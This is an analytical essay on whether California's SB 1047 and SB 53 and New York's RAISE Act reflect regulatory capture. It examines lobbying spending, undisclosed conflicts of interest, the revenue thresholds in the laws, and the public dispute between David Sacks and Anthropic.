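Google's total is the easiest figure to misread. CalMatters (2024) reported that it was the largest quarterly sum from any organisation in a decade. Google gave $2.75 million of it to the California Taxpayers Association and $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The two associations spent $9.7 million on media consultants and advertisements against two bills that would have made technology companies help fund journalism. Route Fifty (2026) later wrote that Google had spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a journalism bill, which could easily be read as meaning that a large sum went to fighting AI regulations.

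Excluding the journalism campaign, Google reported spending about $1 million on lobbying that summer. With the totals LAist reported for Amazon and Meta, the three companies' spending comes to about $2.3 million. That is roughly the most they could have spent on SB 1047 under their own names in the quarter, and the real figure must have been well below it because all three were also lobbying on other bills.

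Adding up the opponents' spending would count $7 million twice. Google gave that money to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which also opposed SB 1047, so it appears in both totals. Nearly all of it was spent on newspaper issues rather than AI.

Even a report that names SB 1047 may not show that the filer lobbied on it during that period. According to California Target Book, a political reference service, Amazon listed the bill, along with alcohol policy and five other bills, in its report for October to December 2024, a quarter that began after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. TechEquity Collaborative, a nonprofit, listed it on a report for January to March 2025, after the legislative session that produced the bill had ended. Lobbyists may copy a list of bills from one report to the next. The reports also identify bills only by number, and the legislature reuses its numbers every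 session, so some mentions may refer to a different bill.

The reports also leave out much of the campaign, including op-eds, research grants, and investors' posts on social media. Campaign donations appear in separate records. LAist reported that on September 13 Google gave money to the campaigns of 40 elected officials. That was 15 days after the final vote on SB 1047, so the donations could not have changed any legislator's vote, though a critic might see them as a reward.

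The bill's opponents probably spent more than its supporters, but this is a guess based on the size of the organisations. The opponents included large trade associations with permanent lobbyists in Sacramento and a venture capital firm that hired its own lobbyists, whereas the sponsors were three nonprofits. California could provide firmer evidence by requiring lobbyists' employers to estimate their spending on each major bill.

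### Does an obvious interest need disclosure?

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had campaigned against SB 1047, acknowledged his bias in December 2024. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he told a conference, as Brice (2024) reported in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*. Although he considered this bias obvious, he said that he should be a voice in the debate and not drive it, and admitted that he had been driving it on SB 1047.

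The reply works for a speaker's general interest but not for particular ones. Readers of a letter from Andreessen Horowitz already know that the firm invests in startups, but they might not guess that it also owned part of OpenAI. A sensible rule is that speakers should disclose any stake that their audience could not guess and would want to know about, and both sides broke it.

| Who was speaking | What the audience could see | What it had to learn elsewhere |
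|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, at the Assembly hearing | He ran the sponsor's sister organisation | He owned part of Gray Swan |
| Li, in Fortune | She was a Stanford computer scientist | Andreessen Horowitz had backed her AI company |
| Andreessen Horowitz, for "Little Tech" | It invested in startups | It also had stakes in OpenAI and Facebook |
| Chamber of Progress, to the Senate committee | It represented the technology industry | Which large companies paid for it |
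| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | It was the Center's lobbying arm | Who paid for its lobbying |

Hendrycks's and Li's omissions are the most serious because both were speaking as scientists. A legislator expects a trade association to represent its members' interests, but she may trust an academic on a technical point she cannot check. The investors' omission is less serious because their opposition was never in doubt, and knowing about OpenAI would have changed a reader's view of their slogan more than of their arguments.

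These interests don't make anyone's argument true or false, and some claims could be checked against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. This was wrong, because the text at the time said that the required assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Li's warning about the kill switch was out of date by August, because the Assembly had limited the duty to models that the developer still controlled. Her broader fear for open-source AI was reasonable, and her investor's involvement does not weaken it.

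Motives matter more when a claim depends on the speaker's judgement. Nobody could tell from reading the bill whether founders would leave California, as investors said, or whether the next generation of AI models could help people cause mass casualties, as safety advocates said. Legislators had good reason to discount the first claim because the investors stood to lose money. They should also have been a little wary of the second, since people who have built careers on a danger may overestimate it even if they own no shares in any company. The best remedy was to ask people without such commitments, but the committees seldom did, since sponsors and opponents generally choose the main witnesses.

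## The same charge against SB 53 and Anthropic

In 2025 Wiener returned with a much milder bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote, and Newsom signed it on September 29. Two weeks later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. The charge is stronger against Anthropic than it was against any lab in 2024, because Anthropic wanted the law and helped shape it. It is still weak, because SB 53 requires very little of companies smaller than Anthropic.

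### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Fei-Fei Li led the working group that Newsom set up after his veto, with Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Wiener based SB 53 on the group's June 2025 report, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The Senate gave final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

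SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", their own plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The framework must cover topics such as cybersecurity and the use of outside testers, but the law sets no standard that the tests or safeguards must meet. Wiener dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, its shutdown requirement and the cloud companies' duty to check their customers. A developer can be fined for breaking its own published promises, but the law creates no new liability for harm that others do with its model. That removes most of the reason SB 1047 gave developers to stop publishing their models.

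| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing power | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Main safety duty | Reasonable care, and no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Publish a framework and follow it | Same as SB 53, but describing safeguards "in detail" |
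| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The revenue cutoff matters most for the capture charge. It counts the revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A company with revenue below $500 million that trains a model above 10^26 operations only has to report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses.

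Suppose a new lab raises $2 billion, spends $200 million training a model with 2×10^26 operations, and earns $50 million from it in the first year. SB 1047 would have given this lab the same duties as Google. SB 53 requires it to publish little more than a web page about the model. The full duties apply only in the year after its revenue passes $500 million, when it can easily pay for them.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies might keep training just under 10^26 operations, or restructure to keep their revenue under $500 million. Splitting up a company would not get it under the revenue limit, because the law counts its affiliates' revenue. Turning away customers to avoid writing a framework would make no sense.

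SB 53 also settled the investors' complaint about shifting thresholds. An earlier draft let the Attorney General redefine who the law covered. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year starting in 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

### Where the labs stood

Anthropic was the only AI lab listed as a supporter of SB 53 in the committee's September 11 analysis. Amodei said he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its precise tests might have quickly become outdated, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. He liked that SB 53 treated large and small companies differently. He also said Anthropic did not want to hold back competitors, or even be "accused of stifling competition".

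On August 11, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with SB 53 if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported. The final law granted a small part of this request by letting California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, accept federal rules as a substitute if they are at least as strict.

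Most of the trade associations that had opposed SB 1047 also opposed SB 53. The Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue cutoff from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

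This history supports a different charge of capture, in which an industry that cannot stop a rule gets legislators to weaken it. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Even Newsom, whom the group quoted, said the law "does a little, not enough". But the law was also weak because Wiener needed the signature of Newsom, who had vetoed a stronger bill a year before.

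SB 53 gave critics less reason to look for a private stake among its sponsors. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, but for SB 53 the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The law also created few customers for auditors or testers, because it does not require audits or tests. Developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, which may encourage some developers to hire one.

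### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Hochul signed only after legislators agreed to adopt California's revenue cutoff, drop the ban and cut the penalties by 90 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version.

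New York brought back one capture risk that California had avoided, because large developers will fund the new office in the Department of Financial Services that will oversee them. Critics of SB 1047 made the same objection to the Frontier Model Division, which would have been funded by fees from the companies it regulated. The New York office will not license models, though, so a lab that captured it could win lenient treatment but could not shut out a rival.

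### Sacks against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that he called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's cofounder and head of policy, who had shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Lee (2025) noted in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks was a venture capitalist, so he too belonged to an industry with money at stake.

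Clark's essay shows that Anthropic's leaders talk about danger in public, but not that they exaggerate it to gain an advantage. Clark could have written the same essay if he were simply worried.

Sacks's claim about the "regulatory frenzy" is easier to check and mostly wrong. Wiener outlined SB 1047 in 2023, and Anthropic refused to support the bill until legislators weakened it. New York legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. These laws came mainly from legislators and advocacy groups, and Anthropic supported them later.

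Sacks's best evidence was Anthropic's lobbying against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress considered in 2025. The moratorium would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act without putting a federal law in their place. But the Senate rejected it 99 to 1, so Anthropic can hardly have decided the matter alone.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, as reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Anthropic replied in full on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025).

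Amodei wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had backed SB 53 because Congress was too slow. He said the company had supported the exemption for firms with less than $500 million in revenue "to protect startups" and proposed an early version of it. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us".

The exemption is strong evidence because it is in the law and protects the companies that Sacks said Anthropic was damaging. The committee gave the same reason when it amended the bill earlier in 2025 to add a revenue cutoff, which was then $100 million.

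Amodei's point about customers is weaker, because it shows only that Anthropic has no reason to hurt startups that buy from it. Anthropic gains when a startup builds an accounting tool on its model, but loses when a startup trains a rival model or publishes one for free. A company could easily want more startups of the first kind and fewer of the second.

A sceptic might ask whether Anthropic had proposed an exemption for itself, but its 2025 revenue was well above the $500 million cutoff in SB 53. That was the year that counted, because the law took effect on January 1, 2026. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's annual revenue pace had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, and steady growth between those figures would have brought in about $3 billion in those months alone. The question is still fair, because his figures suggest that Anthropic may have earned less than $500 million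 in 2024, so SB 53 might have exempted it if the law had applied in 2025.

### What Anthropic stood to gain

The capture charge against the labs of 2024 failed largely because they opposed SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53, so it cannot use that defence. It also stood to gain, as it would have from SB 1047's clause on protocols, because SB 53 made rivals do work that Anthropic already did. The California Senate press release said that writing the labs' voluntary commitments into law would "establish a level playing field", which benefits any company already keeping its commitments. Anthropic could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, sincere about the danger while still gaining from the law.

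Anthropic's gain must have been small, however. The rivals that SB 53 covers include Google and OpenAI, which already published similar documents and could easily pay for them. An extra $5 million a year would hardly affect any of the covered rivals, so Anthropic would win few customers from them. Smaller rivals pay almost nothing under the law.

Supporting the law was also risky for Anthropic. The company had a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, and its support angered the White House official in charge of AI policy. A company that cared only about profit would probably not have taken that risk for such a minor advantage over Google.

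A stronger version of the charge is that SB 53 was a first step. Amodei said it could have gone further, and a later law requiring approvals or strict technical standards might favour the leading labs much more. But nobody can judge that law until it is written, and if it kept the revenue cutoff, it would still exempt new companies.

Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group behind SB 53, later joined Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer, which gives critics another reason for suspicion. There is no evidence that he had the job in mind when the group reported in June 2025, but a rule requiring such advisers to wait a year or two before joining an affected company would have made this easier to judge.

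*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report on how to implement SB 53, lists where its contributors now work. Michael Chen, one of the writers, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services. Two others are at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. In 2024, Ball warned that people who help write AI safety laws are well placed to get jobs enforcing them. Chen's move is a mild example of what Ball meant, though Chen worked on advice about an existing law, and the state needs staff who understand it.

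### What the critics of SB 1047 said next

Ball was one of the few prominent critics of SB 1047 to welcome its successor, SB 53. By then he had worked as a White House adviser on AI. He called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices", according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. He told Transformer that the bill would do little for Americans worried about their jobs or their children, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

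These comments are consistent with Ball's objections in 2024 to the burden on open models and to an office with wide powers that interest groups could use for their own purposes. SB 53 has neither a duty of care over modified copies nor an office that can change the rules. He made the comments about a year before the Carnegie report made his move to OpenAI public, so they are better evidence of his own views than anything he says about regulation now.

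*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, found signs of an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks and listed similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

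Industry opponents of SB 1047 largely kept their position on SB 53 but changed their reasons. In 2024 they had complained most loudly about liability and "Little Tech". In 2025, Transformer reported, they told Wiener's office that SB 53 would mean needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. Calvin, who had moved to Encode and was lobbying for the bill, concluded that "some of these folks are just never going to be happy". A more charitable reading is that Wiener had met the objection about small companies, and the opponents moved on to the objections that remained. Either way, the change suggests that fear of entrenchment was only part of why they had opposed SB 1047.

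Some free-market writers objected to state AI laws altogether. The Civitas Institute, at the University of Texas at Austin, argued that states should be cautious about regulating how companies train models, since one state's mistakes could deprive the whole country of useful inventions. No revenue cutoff could resolve that objection, because it is about who makes the rules.

### Election money

The investors who had led the campaign against SB 1047 turned to elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's cofounder and president, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future, which announced that it had more than $100 million. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Meta set up its own committee for California. That November, Leading the Future picked Bores, the RAISE Act's author in the New York Assembly, as its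 first target.

This alliance makes it harder to believe the investors' 2024 claim that regulation would protect labs such as OpenAI from startups. A year later, OpenAI's president, Brockman, was helping them pay to stop regulation. He does not speak for the company, but he is an unlikely ally if OpenAI's leaders expected regulation to enrich them.

Anthropic backed the other side in February 2026, when it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift was about a fifth of what Leading the Future had started with. It confirms Sacks's view that Anthropic was working hard for regulation, and Stigler would have expected an industry to pay politicians for rules it wanted. But it doesn't show why Anthropic wanted regulation, since people also spend money on causes they believe in. Both sides were trying to buy influence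 over rules that would affect their own profits.

### The charge in 2026

Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, renewed the charge in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker claimed on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic denied the claim. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Sacks again accused the company of using fear to win rules that only it could easily follow. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, similarly argued that more regulation would "entrench Anthropic" and undermine its competitors.

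Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to make proposals that would slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. SB 53 supports this, as does the fine-tuning exemption that Anthropic requested in 2024. He also said that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because training and running the models takes so much computing power.

Sacks's new argument was that a regulatory agency, "a DMV for AI", would leave models waiting in long queues for approval. This is a sound objection to licensing, and the delay could hurt newcomers more than the leading labs, which can keep earning from popular models already on sale. But SB 53 doesn't make developers wait, since they can publish their reports on the day they release a model.

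Kahn answered Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow many rules that big chains manage more easily. The example supports modest safety rules in general, but it is weak evidence about AI labs. Anyone with a few hundred thousand dollars can open a café, while a frontier AI company needs billions, so there are very few new entrants for a bad rule to discourage.

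In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. It had told Wiener in 2024 that Washington should regulate frontier models, so this was less of a reversal than it seems. Two leading labs now want federal regulation, which gives critics more reason to read the details of whatever Congress considers. Signs of capture could include a requirement for approval before release, technical standards copied from one lab's procedures, and the absence of a cutoff for small companies. The labs might also want a federal law simply because it could reduce their own burden by replacing the state ones.

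### SB 53's first year

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, but its cost to developers depends partly on decisions the state has yet to make. Ziosi and colleagues discuss how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports. A framework that a lab can adapt from an existing document costs little, but one that has to satisfy a demanding official could cost much more.

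The federal reporting rule that Rinehart discussed resembles SB 53 more than SB 1047, because the rule and SB 53 both mainly require paperwork. The highest estimate of the rule's cost was $815,500 a year. That would be about 0.16 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and about 0.001 percent for Anthropic, whose revenue had reached an annual pace of $65 billion by August 2026, according to a report that Kahn cites. The smaller company's share is 130 times larger, as critics of fixed costs would predict, but it is still tiny. SB 53's flat $1 million penalty would also take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, whereas SB 1047 would have tied penalties to the cost of training.

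The effect on new companies will be hard to measure even after several years. Very few companies with revenue near $500 million train models with more than 10^26 operations, so comparing developers just above and just below that line would reveal little. A change in the number of new labs would also prove little, because investment in AI varies so much from year to year for reasons unrelated to California.

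The state's own reports, the first of which are due on January 1, 2027, will cover safety incidents, whistleblower complaints and possible changes to the law's definitions, but not compliance costs. The Department of Technology has to consult industry, academics and open-source developers for its report, so it could easily ask companies what they had spent on compliance.
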